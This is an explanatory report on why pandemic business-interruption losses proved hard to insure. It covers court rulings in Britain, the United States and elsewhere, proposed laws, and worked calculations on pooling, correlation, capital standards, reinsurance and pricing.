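The calculation also depends on how many times each limit applies, and English courts settled parts of that question only after the losses had happened. Kamalee (2026) describes rulings on policies covering a group of companies, in which the courts gave each company its own limit instead of making the group share one. Another case considered whether the losses of the restaurant operator Various Eateries all came from a single occurrence, which would normally put them under one limit. In 2024 the Court of Appeal accepted that the first human infection in Wuhan was a single occurrence, but found it too remote from the restaurants' losses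 to combine them all into one claim. An insurer that had counted one limit per policy might have had several times the exposure it estimated.

### The British test case

Many British firms had non-damage cover that paid after an outbreak of disease nearby, or when the authorities prevented access to the premises. Insurers argued that these clauses did not apply to a national lockdown. In June 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, brought a test case on behalf of policyholders. The case used 21 sample wordings from eight insurers, but its outcome could affect about 700 types of policy, 60 insurers and 370,000 policyholders, according to *Supreme Court judgment handed down in COVID-19 business interruption insurance test case* by Herbert Smith Freehills, the law firm that acted for the FCA.

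The central question was what had caused the closures. A pub's policy might cover interruptions caused by a disease within one mile. Lawyers usually ask whether a loss would have happened "but for" the insured event. The government would have closed the pub even without any local infections, so under that test the local outbreak did not cause the loss. The same would be true of every other pub in the country, so no insurer would owe anything under such a clause. In January 2021 the Supreme Court rejected this approach and held that each case of COVID-19 was a separate and equally effective cause of the losses, so one case within the mile was enough.

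The court also restricted "trends clauses", which let an insurer adjust a claim for what the business would have earned anyway. Insurers could not reduce a pub's claim by arguing that the pandemic would have kept customers away even if the pub had stayed open.

Insurance Journal's *UK Supreme Court Rules Businesses Should Be Insured for COVID-19 Claims* (2021) reported an estimate of £1.2 billion for the resulting claims. Insurers paid more: by March 2023 they had paid £1.41 billion in 36,904 final settlements and another £295 million in interim payments on 1,074 open claims, according to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023). Final settlements averaged about £38,000. The open claims were much larger, with interim payments averaging about £275,000. Insurers had accepted 43,027 claims, about 12% of the 370,000 policyholders whom the case could have affected. These are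 the last figures the FCA plans to publish, and they leave out large commercial contracts, so the full British total is higher than £1.7 billion.

Later rulings on cover have been mixed. In 2024 the Court of Appeal extended the test case's reasoning to policies that cover disease "at the premises", so a single infection there can be enough to trigger cover. In another case, a judge ruled that Aviva did not have to pay a group of Oxford colleges that claimed £62 million in losses, as Law360's *Aviva Not Liable For Oxford Colleges' COVID Losses* reports.

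The largest remaining dispute was over furlough, the scheme in which the British government paid much of the wages of staff who were sent home but kept on. Policyholders wanted insurers to cover those wages in full. In *Bath Racecourse Company Ltd and others (Appellants) v Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe* (2026), the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed insurers to deduct the furlough payments from the payouts. It reasoned that without the scheme the firms would have made some employees redundant, which would also have reduced their claims.

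British insurers had deducted about £1 billion on this basis, according to 7KBW's *Supreme Court judgment in furlough appeal* (2026). That is more than half of the £1.7 billion in the FCA's figures, although the two totals may not cover the same claims. Public support therefore reduced insurers' payouts as well as firms' losses. Few new claims are likely, because the usual six-year period for suing over the first lockdown ended in March 2026.

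Policyholders won in some other countries too. An Irish court found that four pub owners' BI policies covered their losses, and South African rulings led insurers there to start paying. In Australia, some insurers had excluded diseases by referring to the Quarantine Act 1908, which Parliament had since repealed. The New South Wales Court of Appeal refused to enforce those exclusions in November 2020, and some insurers considered raising capital. Australian policyholders have had less success with group claims. In August 2026 the Full Federal Court ended the last two COVID-19 class actions, against QBE and a Lloyd's syndicate, and left policyholders to use the insurers' own claims processes (Romero 2026, *Full Federal Court ends QBE and Lloyd's COVID business interruption class actions*).

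### How American courts ruled

American policyholders had no equivalent of the FCA case, so they sued separately. By the end of February 2022 they had filed about 2,227 COVID-19 coverage cases, 1,974 of which involved BI, according to Hinshaw's *COVID-19 Coverage Litigation* (2022).

At first, whether a policyholder won seemed to depend on whether the policy had a virus exclusion. A litigation tracker at the University of Pennsylvania had recorded 45 rulings on insurers' motions to dismiss by late October 2020. Judges granted 24 of 29 motions where the policy had a virus exclusion, but only 7 of 16 where it did not. Policyholders without the exclusion were also more likely to refile after a dismissal. Bender (2021), in *Update on Dismissals Without Prejudice*, examined 30 cases in which a judge had dismissed the claim but allowed the policyholder to revise it. Nine of the 11 policyholders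 without a virus exclusion filed a new version, compared with 5 of the 19 with an exclusion.

Courts were split at first, but by mid-December 2021 insurers had won more than 95% of 570 federal rulings on motions to dismiss and more than 76% of 176 state rulings, according to JD Supra's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage Litigation*. Most of these judges found no "direct physical loss or damage", so the policies did not cover the losses even if they had no virus exclusion. By March 2022, nine federal appeals courts had ruled for insurers (Claims Journal, 2022).

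The gap between federal and state courts mattered because insurers could often choose between them. State law governs insurance contracts, but a company sued in another state can usually move a large case to federal court. Insurers had done so in 358 of the 1,099 federal cases on the Pennsylvania tracker by January 2021. The federal judges then had to interpret state law, often before the state's highest court had ruled on the question.

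Robinson Cole's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025) compares how the highest courts of Pennsylvania and North Carolina reached opposite conclusions in 2024. The Pennsylvania case concerned a dental practice whose policy paid for losses during the "period of restoration". An undamaged office needs no repairs and so has no such period. The judges therefore concluded that coverage required a physical change to the property that called for repair or replacement.

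The North Carolina case concerned restaurants insured by Cincinnati Insurance. Their policies did not define "direct physical loss", had no virus exclusion, and could pay for up to 12 months even if nothing needed repair. The court held that a reasonable owner could expect "direct physical loss" to include losing the use of a dining room under a government order. On the same day, it ruled against Cato, a clothing chain, because Cato's policy excluded contamination.

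The restaurants had silent cover, insurers' term for exposure to a risk that a policy neither names nor excludes. Insurers have lost heavily on such exposure before, when workers and others sued over asbestos and courts interpreted old liability policies more broadly than insurers had expected. Gron and Tsvetkov put the eventual cost at about $100 billion and say it contributed to some insurers' insolvency, even though the claims arrived over decades.

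North Carolina's ruling is unlikely to have a similar effect. McGuireWoods' *North Carolina Supreme Court Unlocks the Door to COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage* (2024) identifies Vermont's as the only other state supreme court to side with policyholders. Robinson Cole adds that policies in North Carolina usually give owners only two or three years to sue, and that time had already passed when the court ruled.

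Owners who had already lost in federal court could not easily reopen their cases. The restaurant chain Golden Corral lost in North Carolina in 2021 and asked to reopen its case after the 2024 state ruling. A federal appeals court refused in July 2026 (Rabb 2026, *Appeals Court Won't Budge in Golden Corral COVID Case Despite 2024 Ruling*). The judges acknowledged that the lower court might well have decided differently if the state ruling had come first, but they gave more weight to the finality of judgments. They also noted that the policies in the two cases were worded differently.

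### Bills to make insurers pay

In spring 2020, American legislators proposed laws that might have made insurers pay firms with business-interruption policies even if the wording excluded the loss. The OECD lists such proposals in nine jurisdictions, including New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Washington, D.C. A Californian proposal would have required courts to presume that the virus was present and had damaged the property, unless the insurer proved otherwise.

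Insurers replied that such laws would bankrupt them and violate the constitution. They had collected no premiums for these losses and held no reserves against them. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors also warned in May 2020 that forcing insurers to cover excluded losses could threaten other policyholders and financial stability, and the association of American state regulators issued a similar warning. The OECD added that a law in one country could pass losses to reinsurers in another.

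Insurers would also have had difficulty paying quickly. Gron and Tsvetkov cite an estimate of more than 30 million potential claims from small businesses, ten times the record number that insurers handled after the 2005 hurricanes. American property and casualty insurers held $104 billion in cash and short-term investments. Even under the lower estimate of $165–246 billion for three months of small firms' claims, they would have had to sell bonds and shares while markets were under strain.

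Policyholders' lawyers disputed the claim that business-interruption insurance had never covered such losses. John Ellison of the law firm Reed Smith told Reuters that courts had previously made insurers pay for physical loss without physical damage, for example when asbestos or pollution made a building unusable. Roy Freiman, who introduced the New Jersey bill, agreed that the bill should not bankrupt insurers but wanted them to find "some place between 100% denial and insolvency".

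The solvency argument is strong against a law that overrides every exclusion, because it would expose insurers to most of the losses of every firm with BI cover. The argument is much weaker against paying claims under policies that had no exclusion, which Tyler Leverty estimated at only millions of dollars a month. The British payments also show that insurers can pay the claims that follow a broad court ruling on non-damage cover. Howden called the industry's total COVID-19 losses "eminently manageable".

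None of the state bills appears to have become law. Sponsors in Washington, D.C., and Louisiana dropped theirs within months, and the New Jersey bill stalled while Freiman waited for the industry to offer an alternative. A federal proposal would have let insurers pay some excluded claims voluntarily and recover the money from the government.

Insurers added communicable disease exclusions to many policies soon after the pandemic began, and new P&C losses fell from more than $30 billion in 2020 to $1.5 billion in 2021. Howden expected these exclusions to keep P&C claims low even if governments ordered further shutdowns.

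## Why does pooling fail when every policyholder loses at once?

After 2020 many insurers excluded pandemic closures from their policies instead of charging more to cover them. Higher premiums help little when nearly every policyholder claims in the same year, because the insurer then needs capital close to the full sum it has promised. Even a much weaker correlation between policyholders' losses can remove most of the benefit of pooling.

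### What adding policyholders achieves

An insurer's capital has to absorb the difference between actual and expected claims. Variance measures how large that difference tends to be. It is the average of the squared difference, and its square root is the standard deviation. Correlation measures how closely two firms' losses move together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide.

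Suppose an insurer covers n firms. Each firm's yearly loss has variance s², and the losses of any two firms have correlation r. The variance of total claims is the sum of the n individual variances, each s², and the covariances of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of firms, each rs². The average loss per firm is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

Variance of the average loss = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] ÷ n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

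Adding policyholders shrinks (1 − r)/n towards zero but doesn't change r, the correlation between their losses. If losses are unrelated (r = 0), the variance of the average claim is s²/n, so an insurer can halve the standard deviation by covering four times as many firms. If losses always coincide (r = 1), the variance stays at s², so an insurer with a million customers faces as much uncertainty per customer as an insurer with one.

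The same formula shows how many unrelated firms would give the same variance as a correlated pool.

| Correlation between any two firms | Equivalent number of unrelated firms, if the insurer covers 10,000 | If it covers 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 909 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the correlation between firms' losses is 0.01, the average loss in a pool of 10,000 firms is no more predictable than in a pool of 99 firms with unrelated losses. Adding another 990,000 firms helps only as much as adding one more unrelated firm. Khanna and colleagues suggest that insurance depends less on the law of large numbers than on what they jokingly call "the law of low correlation". In their simulation, a pool of 1,000 policyholders with almost perfectly correlated losses behaves like a pool of fewer than ten.

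A single figure for correlation can also mislead, because losses may be unrelated in ordinary years and coincide in a disaster. Suppose fires strike 2% of firms at random each year, and there is also a 1% yearly chance of a closure order that costs every firm as much as a fire. An insurer has about a three in four chance of seeing no closure in 30 years. If it sees none and estimates the correlation from its own records, it will get roughly zero, but the true figure is 0.33. Khanna and colleagues recall that critics of financial risk models made a similar point after the financial crisis, because risk managers had not considered that borrowers would behave differently in extreme conditions.

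### Ten thousand firms

If the insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 3% chance per year of losing $100,000, it expects 300 claims a year, costing $30 million. In this example, it collects exactly $30 million a year in premiums and has no expenses.

If the losses are unrelated, the standard deviation of the number of claims is √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17. In 99% of years the insurer will receive no more than about 340 claims, which cost $34 million. To pay every claim in those years, it needs $4 million of capital, 13% of the $30 million expected loss.

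In an example from Khanna and colleagues, each homeowner has a $100,000 house and a 10% chance of losing it, so the expected loss is $10,000. To be 99% sure of covering all losses, members of a pool of 100 must be ready to pay $18,000 each, while members of a pool of 10,000 need only $10,700 each.

Now suppose that a single closure order causes all the losses. Each firm still has a 3% chance of losing $100,000, so the expected loss is still $30 million, or $3,000 per firm. But claims are zero in 97% of years and $1 billion in the other 3%. To pay all claims in 99% of years, the insurer must be able to pay the whole $1 billion. The year's premiums cover $30 million of that, so it needs $970 million of capital, about 32 times the expected loss.

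Pooling does not reduce the reserves these firms need if they all lose at once. The pool must hold $1 billion, the same total as if each firm kept its own $100,000 in reserve. To cover unrelated fires, the pool would need only $34 million.

The rarer a shared event is, the more capital insurers need relative to the expected loss. If the event has a yearly chance p, the capital needed to pay for it in full is (1 − p)/p times the expected loss, which is 32 times for a 3% chance and 99 times for a 1% chance. Investors want a return on this capital even in years without a closure, so the premium would have to be well above $3,000.

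### Why a 99% standard can require no capital

A rule that insurers must be able to pay their claims in 99% of years works well for unrelated fires, but it can fail completely for a rare shared event. If the closure order has a yearly chance of 0.9% instead of 3%, the insurer has no claims in 99.1% of years. It therefore meets the 99% standard with no capital, and the first closure leaves it owing $1 billion. Raising the standard to 99.5% would require capital for this event, but not for one with a 0.4% chance.

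Expected shortfall avoids this problem by averaging the losses over a stated fraction of the worst years, here the worst 1%. With a 0.9% chance of closure, nine-tenths of those years have a $1 billion loss and the rest have none, so the expected shortfall is $900 million. Premiums cover $9 million of that, so the insurer needs $891 million of capital.

| Losses of the 10,000 firms | Expected loss | Capital to pay in 99% of years | Capital to cover the 1% expected shortfall |
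|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, 3% chance each | $30 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| All together, 3% chance | $30 million | $970 million | $970 million |
| All together, 0.9% chance | $9 million | None | $891 million |

Actuaries also call expected shortfall "tail value at risk". An example in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *080 Calculations* shows how it can reveal a danger that a percentage standard misses. The loss is 65 at both the 85% and 90% levels, so moving from one standard to the other would not require more capital, but the average loss beyond the level rises from 88 to 100.

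The difference between the two measures matters for pandemics because the frequency of pandemics is so uncertain. Schanz and colleagues use an interval of 30 to 40 years, which implies a yearly chance of about 3%. In *Insurability of pandemic risks*, Gründl, Guxha and colleagues (2021) take one pandemic every 100 years as their main assumption, because they compare COVID-19 with the influenza pandemic of 1918–19. In the 10,000-firm example, a 99% standard would require $970 million under the first estimate and nothing under the second.

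An insurer that holds capital equal to its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years, may also be unable to pay. If the closure has a 0.1% chance each year, expected shortfall is $100 million, a tenth of what the insurer would owe if the closure happened.

### Adding uncertainty about the size of losses

An insurance pool works best when it is large, its losses are accidental and unrelated, and the insurer knows their probabilities. Before a lockdown, nobody knows how many sectors the government will close, how completely or for how long, or how well people will comply. Hartwig, Niehaus and Qiu (2020) constructed numerical examples that add such uncertainty and correlation in steps, and Schanz and colleagues reported the results in 2021. The examples cover one year, ignore administrative costs, require a 99% probability of solvency, and assume that every firm loses exactly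 $100,000.

| Assumptions about losses | Capital as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|
| Ideal conditions for pooling | 55% |
| The size of each loss is uncertain | 170% |
| Average loss size is also correlated across the whole pool | About 750% |
| The frequency of losses is correlated too | 950% |
| Natural catastrophes: losses are correlated within each of 20 groups, but not between groups | 220% |

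The ideal pool needs 55%, compared with 13% for the 10,000 firms. A smaller number of expected claims would explain the difference. A pool that expects about 20 equal, unrelated claims a year needs roughly 55%, while the 10,000 firms expect 300 claims.

The largest increase, from 170% to 750%, comes from correlation in the size of losses. If a lockdown lasts three months instead of one, every closed firm's claim roughly triples, and a larger pool gives no protection. Schanz and colleagues point out that insurers can reduce this effect with lower policy limits.

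The small size of the last step, from 750% to 950%, depends on the order in which the assumptions are added. In the 10,000-firm example, where every loss is the same size, correlated frequency alone raises the requirement from 13% to more than 3,000%. Because Hartwig, Niehaus and Qiu use a 99% standard, their method would understate the capital needed for a shared event with a yearly chance below 1%.

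### Which catastrophes can insurers pool?

A natural catastrophe can hit everyone in one region and leave other regions untouched. Suppose the 10,000 firms are in 20 regions of 500 firms each, and each region has a 3% yearly chance of a disaster that costs every firm there $100,000. If the disasters are unrelated, three or fewer will happen in 99% of years. Three disasters cost $150 million, so the insurer needs $120 million of capital on top of premiums. That is four times the expected loss, but only an eighth of what it would need if all the regions suffered together.

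Pooling can save money even when losses are only partly independent. *Global risk pooling mitigates financial risk from drought in hydropower-dependent countries* estimates that the countries it examines would need $4 billion in reserves if each prepared separately for a hydropower shortage. A joint pool would need $2.7 billion, about a third less, because power generation is relatively weakly correlated across these countries.

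Richter and Wilson (2020) explain in *Covid-19* that insurers normally handle catastrophes by spreading the risk across regions, but that this helps much less when a virus can quickly reach a large part of the world.

The pandemic did not create the same problem for life and health insurers. Even a severe pandemic kills only a fraction of policyholders, while a closure order can affect almost every firm in an industry. When more people die, some life insurers also pay less on annuities, which provide an income for as long as the customer lives, and this offsets some of the extra claims on life policies. *The possibilities and limits of insurance as governance in insuring pandemics* reports that these effects roughly cancelled out during COVID-19. Health insurers paid for COVID-19 treatment, but hospitals had limited capacity and postponed other procedures. A deadlier disease would put more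 strain on insurers. Schanz and colleagues cite an estimate that a repeat of the 1918–19 influenza pandemic would cost American life insurers 25% of their capital.

Insurers could also pool pandemics with unrelated catastrophes. In Schanz and colleagues' 2021 report, Gordon Woo of the risk-modelling company RMS notes that the major catastrophes of the early 21st century came in different years: the September 11 attacks in 2001, the Indian Ocean tsunami in 2004, Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Japanese earthquake in 2011, the WannaCry cyberattack in 2017 and COVID-19 in 2020. An insurer that covered all of them would have had steadier claims than one that covered only one kind. Its errors in estimating how often each kind occurs might also partly cancel out, since different teams model different dangers.

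Pooling unrelated risks works best if they are of similar size. Gründl and colleagues estimate that the expected shortfall of their pandemic cover is 50 to 100 times that of natural catastrophes in any American region. If an insurer adds ten unrelated risks of $20 million each to a possible $1 billion loss from closures, its worst case is $1.2 billion, and closures account for five-sixths of it. The risks may not be fully independent either. Schanz and colleagues mention that working from home during a pandemic could expose employers to more cyberattacks.

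### Pooling over time

Firms that all lose in the same year can still spread the loss over many years. Suppose the 10,000 firms together pay their $30 million a year into a fund that earns no interest. After 33 years it will hold about $1 billion, enough to pay for one closure that affects all of them.

With a 3% yearly chance of a closure, there is a 63% chance that one will come within the first 33 years. If it comes at the end of the fifth year, the fund holds $150 million and must borrow $850 million to pay every claim. At an interest rate of 3.5%, interest alone would take almost all of the $30 million that firms pay each year. The fund would have to raise its charges to repay the debt and prepare for the next closure.

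A private fund would struggle to borrow to pay claims and then repay the debt from later premiums. After the closure, its customers would be paying mainly for past losses, and they could switch to a new insurer with no debts. Lenders would anticipate this and might refuse to lend. A government can avoid this problem by making participation compulsory or by repaying the debt from taxes. Schanz and colleagues regard the ability to tax and borrow as the main reason governments can carry a risk that insurers cannot. Compulsory participation also brings in firms that would otherwise stay out because they expect free government aid in a disaster, a problem economists call the Samaritan's dilemma.

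Private contracts can spread losses over time on a smaller scale. In finite risk reinsurance, an insurer and a reinsurer sign a multi-year contract whose price reflects investment income and the insurer's own losses. Schanz and colleagues caution that such contracts transfer little risk over their full term, so regulators have questioned whether they count as insurance. Some mutual insurers can charge their members extra after a loss, but members would have little money to pay after a general closure.

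The American terrorism insurance programme uses the government's powers more directly. Khanna and colleagues explain that the federal government promises to share large losses without charging insurers in advance or keeping a reserve. In some circumstances it can recover its payments afterwards through surcharges.

Gründl and colleagues estimated how much a 50-year scheme would help with pandemics. Their hypothetical contract pays American workers $2,000 a month for 12 months if they lose their jobs in a pandemic. They modeled possible losses using the relationship between infections and new unemployment claims in more than 3,000 American counties in the first half of 2020. They simulated 50 years of losses 10,000 times, with a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic, and calculated the average yearly loss in each simulation. All insurers would have to participate in the scheme, and a government or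 similar institution would borrow if the fund ran short.

For an insurer with 1% of the market, the scheme reduced the 1% expected shortfall from $46 billion to $23 billion. That is still more than 130 times the $170 million that an insurer with 1% of the Mid-Atlantic natural catastrophe market would face. The estimated premium fell only moderately.

These dollar figures are too large to take literally. Gründl and colleagues estimate the industry's expected shortfall at $4.6 trillion. At $24,000 per claim, that is 192 million claims, more than eight times the 22.4 million jobs that American employers cut in spring 2020. If pandemics came every 20 years instead of every 100, their estimate would rise to $32.4 trillion, which is about four claims for every American at the same cost per claim. A likely cause is that they scaled each county's predicted claims up to the whole country and fitted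 a log-normal curve, which has no upper limit.

The missing limit also affects the finding that pooling over time halves expected shortfall. Without a limit, one extreme pandemic can dominate a 50-year average. Pooling over time works much better when each policy has a limit. If the 10,000 firms face a 1% yearly chance of losing exactly $1 billion in total, the worst 1% of 50-year periods contain about three closures on average. Spreading those losses over 50 years reduces the expected shortfall from $1 billion to about $63 million a year, or by 94%.

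Even that calculation assumes the scheme lasts for half a century. Insurers would enter and leave the market over that time, and the scheme would have to decide how much of the existing debt or surplus belonged to each. It would also need to charge insurers according to their risk, which requires a credible estimate of how often pandemics happen. Gründl and colleagues describe their result as the most such a scheme could achieve under a "benevolent government".

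### Are lockdowns random?

Schanz and colleagues give another reason why insurers cannot cover pandemic closures. Governments choose to impose lockdowns, so the losses are not random and insurers cannot calculate an expected loss. Schanz also said at an industry panel that coordinated government action had removed the randomness, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Potential solutions to pandemic risk*.

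But insurers routinely cover deliberate acts by other people, such as theft. Insurability usually depends on whether the policyholder can control or foresee the loss. Khanna and colleagues give the example of a house fire, which an insurer can cover if it is accidental but not if the owner starts it. They conclude that closure orders can pass this test if the firm buys its policy before the outbreak, because the timing and location of the orders are uncertain. A firm that buys cover after a virus has spread across the country already expects to claim. Once an outbreak had begun, insurers would therefore need to stop selling new policies or exclude that outbreak from them.

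Khanna and colleagues say terrorism fails the test because attackers plan it. But the victims have no more control over an attack than a restaurant owner has over a lockdown, so Khanna and colleagues' reasoning about closure orders should apply to terrorism too.

The objection about expected losses is stronger, but it concerns a lack of data, and data can improve. Before the September 11 attacks, insurers had no terrorism models and often included terrorism cover at no extra charge. Afterwards they developed models and began to price it. For pandemics, Woo suggests also counting near misses, and lists five outbreaks between 2003 and 2014 that could have led to lockdowns, each with a fatality rate of at least 10%: SARS, two strains of bird flu, MERS and Ebola. Such a list is useful for estimating how often a dangerous virus appears, but much less useful for predicting how governments would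 respond.

Insurance could also influence that response. If insurers pay for closures, a government may close businesses sooner or for longer, or do less to prevent an outbreak. Richter and Wilson call this "external moral hazard" because the government, not the policyholder, changes its behaviour. None of these works measures the size of this effect. Long closures can happen without insurance, since governments imposed lockdowns in 2020 even though few firms had cover and the public paid for much of the support.

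An insurer could avoid relying on government decisions by paying when infections reach a stated level, which is the design Gründl and colleagues chose. In their data, however, a given rise in cases was associated with a fall in small firms' revenue that was about 50 times as large in February and March 2020 as it was from April to June. They found no significant relationship from July to September. A policy based on infections could therefore pay a firm far more or less than it had lost. Limited testing early in an outbreak could also delay payment.

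Government decisions may explain only part of the losses, since customers' fear of infection also reduced sales. Gründl and colleagues cite evidence for both causes. Spending fell sharply after stay-at-home orders in sectors that depend on people moving around, but reopening orders did little to restore it. If fear caused most of the losses, the fact that governments chose to lock down does not explain why those losses are uninsurable.

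Closure orders would be much easier to insure against if governments issued them independently. An insurer covering 500 firms in each of 20 countries, with an independent 3% chance of a closure order in each country, would need the same $120 million of capital as the insurer with 20 separate regions. But governments facing the same virus are likely to act at about the same time, as they did in 2020. If they all close businesses together, the insurer again needs $970 million.

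## Why could reinsurers and capital markets not spread the loss?

An insurer with too little capital for a local disaster can buy reinsurance from companies that also cover unrelated disasters elsewhere. In a pandemic, claims arrive from many countries and on several kinds of policy at once, and the investments that insurers would sell to pay them lose value. Reinsurers and investors can still carry some of this risk, but by two estimates the cover costs four to five times the expected loss. Before 2020, hardly anyone bought the little pandemic cover available.

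### Hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan

A reinsurer might promise up to $10 billion for hurricane damage in Florida and up to $10 billion for earthquake damage in Japan. If each disaster has a 1% chance per year, both will happen in the same year only about once in 10,000 years, because hurricanes don't cause earthquakes. So $10 billion of capital is almost always enough to back the reinsurer's $20 billion of promises, while two separate insurers, one in each place, would need $10 billion each. Most insurers operate in a single region or country (Medders and Schwarcz, *Securitizing Pandemic Risk Insurance*, 2022), so they depend on reinsurers to spread risk internationally.

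Pooling risk can save large sums even within one country. Schanz and colleagues cite an estimate that eight American states would need $130 billion to prepare separately for a once-in-a-century hurricane, but only $71 billion if they pooled the risk.

This system has coped with very large losses. Swiss Re's figures, quoted in Richter and Wilson's *Covid-19*, show that natural catastrophes cost insurers $139 billion in 2011 and $144 billion in 2017, two of the worst recent years. The 2011 losses came mainly from earthquakes in Japan and New Zealand and floods in Thailand, and in 2017 three hurricanes struck the United States and the Caribbean. P&C insurers' COVID-19 losses of about $33 billion were less than a quarter of the 2017 total, but only because most policies did not cover closures.

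If the reinsurer covers closure orders in Florida and Japan instead, one virus can trigger claims in both places in the same month, and the reinsurer would need the full $20 billion. Retrocession would not help much, because the companies that sell it would face claims for closures in every country they cover.

### Claims on several kinds of policy

Reinsurers also gain stability from covering many kinds of insurance, because a factory fire does not normally cause a concert to be called off or a customer to go bankrupt. The pandemic, through illness and deaths as well as lockdowns, led to claims on all of these policies:

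- Business-interruption insurance, where the wording covered closures
- Event cancellation insurance
- Trade credit insurance, which pays a supplier whose customers fail to pay their bills
- Workers' compensation, which pays employees who fall ill because of their work
- Life insurance

Richter and Wilson quote a moderate forecast from the broker Willis Towers Watson, in which business interruption and event cancellation made up only about half of the $38 billion in expected claims. If insurers had offered broad cover for closures, they would have had to pay those claims on top of the other half.

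Insurers had tested themselves against pandemics before 2020, but they expected property and casualty claims to be minor. Richter and Wilson, who was chief risk officer of the German insurer Allianz until July 2020, suggest that a "silo mentality" may be one reason for the mistake, since insurers thought of pandemics mainly as a danger to life insurance.

Event cancellation insurance also showed how cover can affect a policyholder's decisions. Wimbledon's organisers had bought pandemic insurance every year since SARS and reportedly recovered almost half of what they lost by cancelling the 2020 tournament. The French Open, which had no such cover, postponed its tournament instead. Richter and Wilson think the insurance may well explain the difference.

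However, some claims fell. *Property/Casualty Insurance Results* (Spector and Gordon, 2021) reports that people drove less during lockdowns and American insurers' losses on private car policies dropped by 13.4% in 2020. Insurers gave customers about $11.5 billion in refunds and other premium relief. Workers' compensation claims barely changed as a share of premiums. Premiums fell by only 0.4%, although APCIA had warned that insurers' revenue would drop significantly in the second quarter.

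American property and casualty insurers' underwriting profit rose from $3.7 billion in 2019 to $5.1 billion in 2020, even though their catastrophe losses more than doubled to $61.7 billion. Their other claims fell by $27.9 billion, but that offset is small compared with the $165–246 billion that three months of small firms' closures might have cost if BI policies had covered them.

### What happened to insurers' investments

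Insurers keep their capital in bonds and shares. After an earthquake they can sell these at close to normal prices, because even a very costly natural disaster has little effect on world markets. A pandemic that closes businesses everywhere also reduces the value of the companies whose shares and bonds insurers hold.

APCIA estimated in May 2020 that falling markets had reduced insurers' capital by $87 billion, which was close to the final figures. American property and casualty insurers lost $83.1 billion on their investments in the first quarter, nearly twice the loss in the previous worst quarter of the past 30 years. Their capital fell by 9%, from $847.8 billion to $771.9 billion, the largest quarterly drop on record (Verisk, *Property/Casualty Insurance Industry Suffered Largest Ever Drop in Surplus*, 2020).

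Capital recovered in each of the next three quarters and ended 2020 at a record $910.2 billion, even after insurers paid shareholders $45.2 billion in dividends. A year later it was $1,032.5 billion, according to Verisk's *Property and Casualty Insurers Experience Underwriting Loss in 2021 but Remain Strong*.

The $87 billion was therefore not a permanent loss. But insurers that had to sell investments in the spring to pay closure claims would have missed the rebound on whatever they sold. The rebound also depended partly on support from governments and central banks, which, according to Richter and Wilson, softened the fall in markets.

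European insurers had a similar first quarter. Regulators there measure an insurer's available capital as a percentage of the capital it is required to hold. Deutsche Bank estimated that market movements reduced this ratio by about 18 percentage points, and other banks' estimates ranged from 16 to 25 points. Insurers still held 180–190% of the required amount.

Allianz had anticipated this link about ten years earlier, when it considered issuing a security that would pay it in a pandemic. It decided to rely on financial markets instead, because put options on shares, which gain value when share prices fall, would protect it just as well in a pandemic for a similar cost and would also pay in an ordinary market crash. That reasoning makes sense only for a company that expects to lose far more on its investments than on claims in a pandemic.

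### Why life and health insurers coped

Deaths in a pandemic are correlated too, yet life insurers' losses stayed manageable. Lower annuity payments offset some of the claims, as the previous section explained, but the more basic reason is that the people most likely to die often have little life insurance. COVID-19 was most dangerous to the old, who are more likely to have retirement savings than large life policies. Many life policies also include savings that the customer has built up, which cover much of the payment on death.

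The 1918–19 influenza pandemic killed many young adults, but death rates were far higher in poorer regions. Richter and Wilson cite estimates of 20 to 34 deaths per 1,000 people in Asia, compared with about 5 in Europe and North America, where life insurance is much more common today. A German study they quote found that a repeat would cost the country's life insurers nearly €5 billion in extra claims, about half of their yearly gross profit.

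Health insurers benefited because people received less treatment for other conditions. At the peak of the SARS epidemic in Taiwan, hospital inpatient care fell by 35% and dental care by 17%. Governments also paid for much of the testing and isolation.

Investors have been willing to take on the risk of pandemic deaths. In 2003 Swiss Re sold $400 million of bonds whose buyers would lose money if death rates rose sharply, and Schanz and colleagues count 27 later bonds that included pandemic risk. Deaths are easier to price than business closures because governments have recorded deaths for generations, while there was no record of worldwide lockdowns before 2020.

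Closures were uninsurable because the potential losses were large as well as correlated. Insurers can cover a risk that affects all their customers if the worst total loss is small compared with their capital. Even a repeat of the 1918–19 flu pandemic would cost American life insurers an estimated 25% of their capital, while business closures could have cost property and casualty insurers all of theirs.

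### How Swiss Re arrives at a price of 12%

Insurers quote the price of catastrophe cover as a rate on line, the yearly premium as a percentage of the maximum payout. Lutz Wilhelmy of Swiss Re calculated this rate for pandemic cover in the 2021 report by Schanz and colleagues. He assumed that a pandemic happens once every 33 years and triggers the maximum payout each time, so the expected loss is 3% of that maximum a year, and the rest of the premium pays for capital.

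| Part of the price | Calculation | Share of the maximum payout |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 ÷ 33 | 3% |
| Frictional cost of capital | 3.75% ÷ (1 − 20%) × 200% × (1 − 70%) = 2.81%, reduced by 30% | 1.97% |
| Market risk premium | 3% × 2.35 | 7.05% |
| Total, before administration | 3% + 1.97% + 7.05% | 12.02% |

The frictional cost is what investors lose by keeping money in an insurance company. The company pays tax on its investment returns before shareholders receive them, regulators restrict what it can do with its capital, managers may not act in shareholders' interests, and large losses can force it into expensive emergency measures. Wilhelmy assumes investors want 3.75 percentage points a year more than a risk-free investment pays. He divides this by 80% to allow for a 20% corporate tax, then doubles it because the insurer holds twice the capital that regulators require.

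Wilhelmy then multiplies by 30%, because he assumes that diversification reduces the extra capital an insurer needs for a pandemic policy by 70%. The policy could cost the insurer its full limit, but a company that also covers fires and storms doesn't need to add that full amount to its capital.

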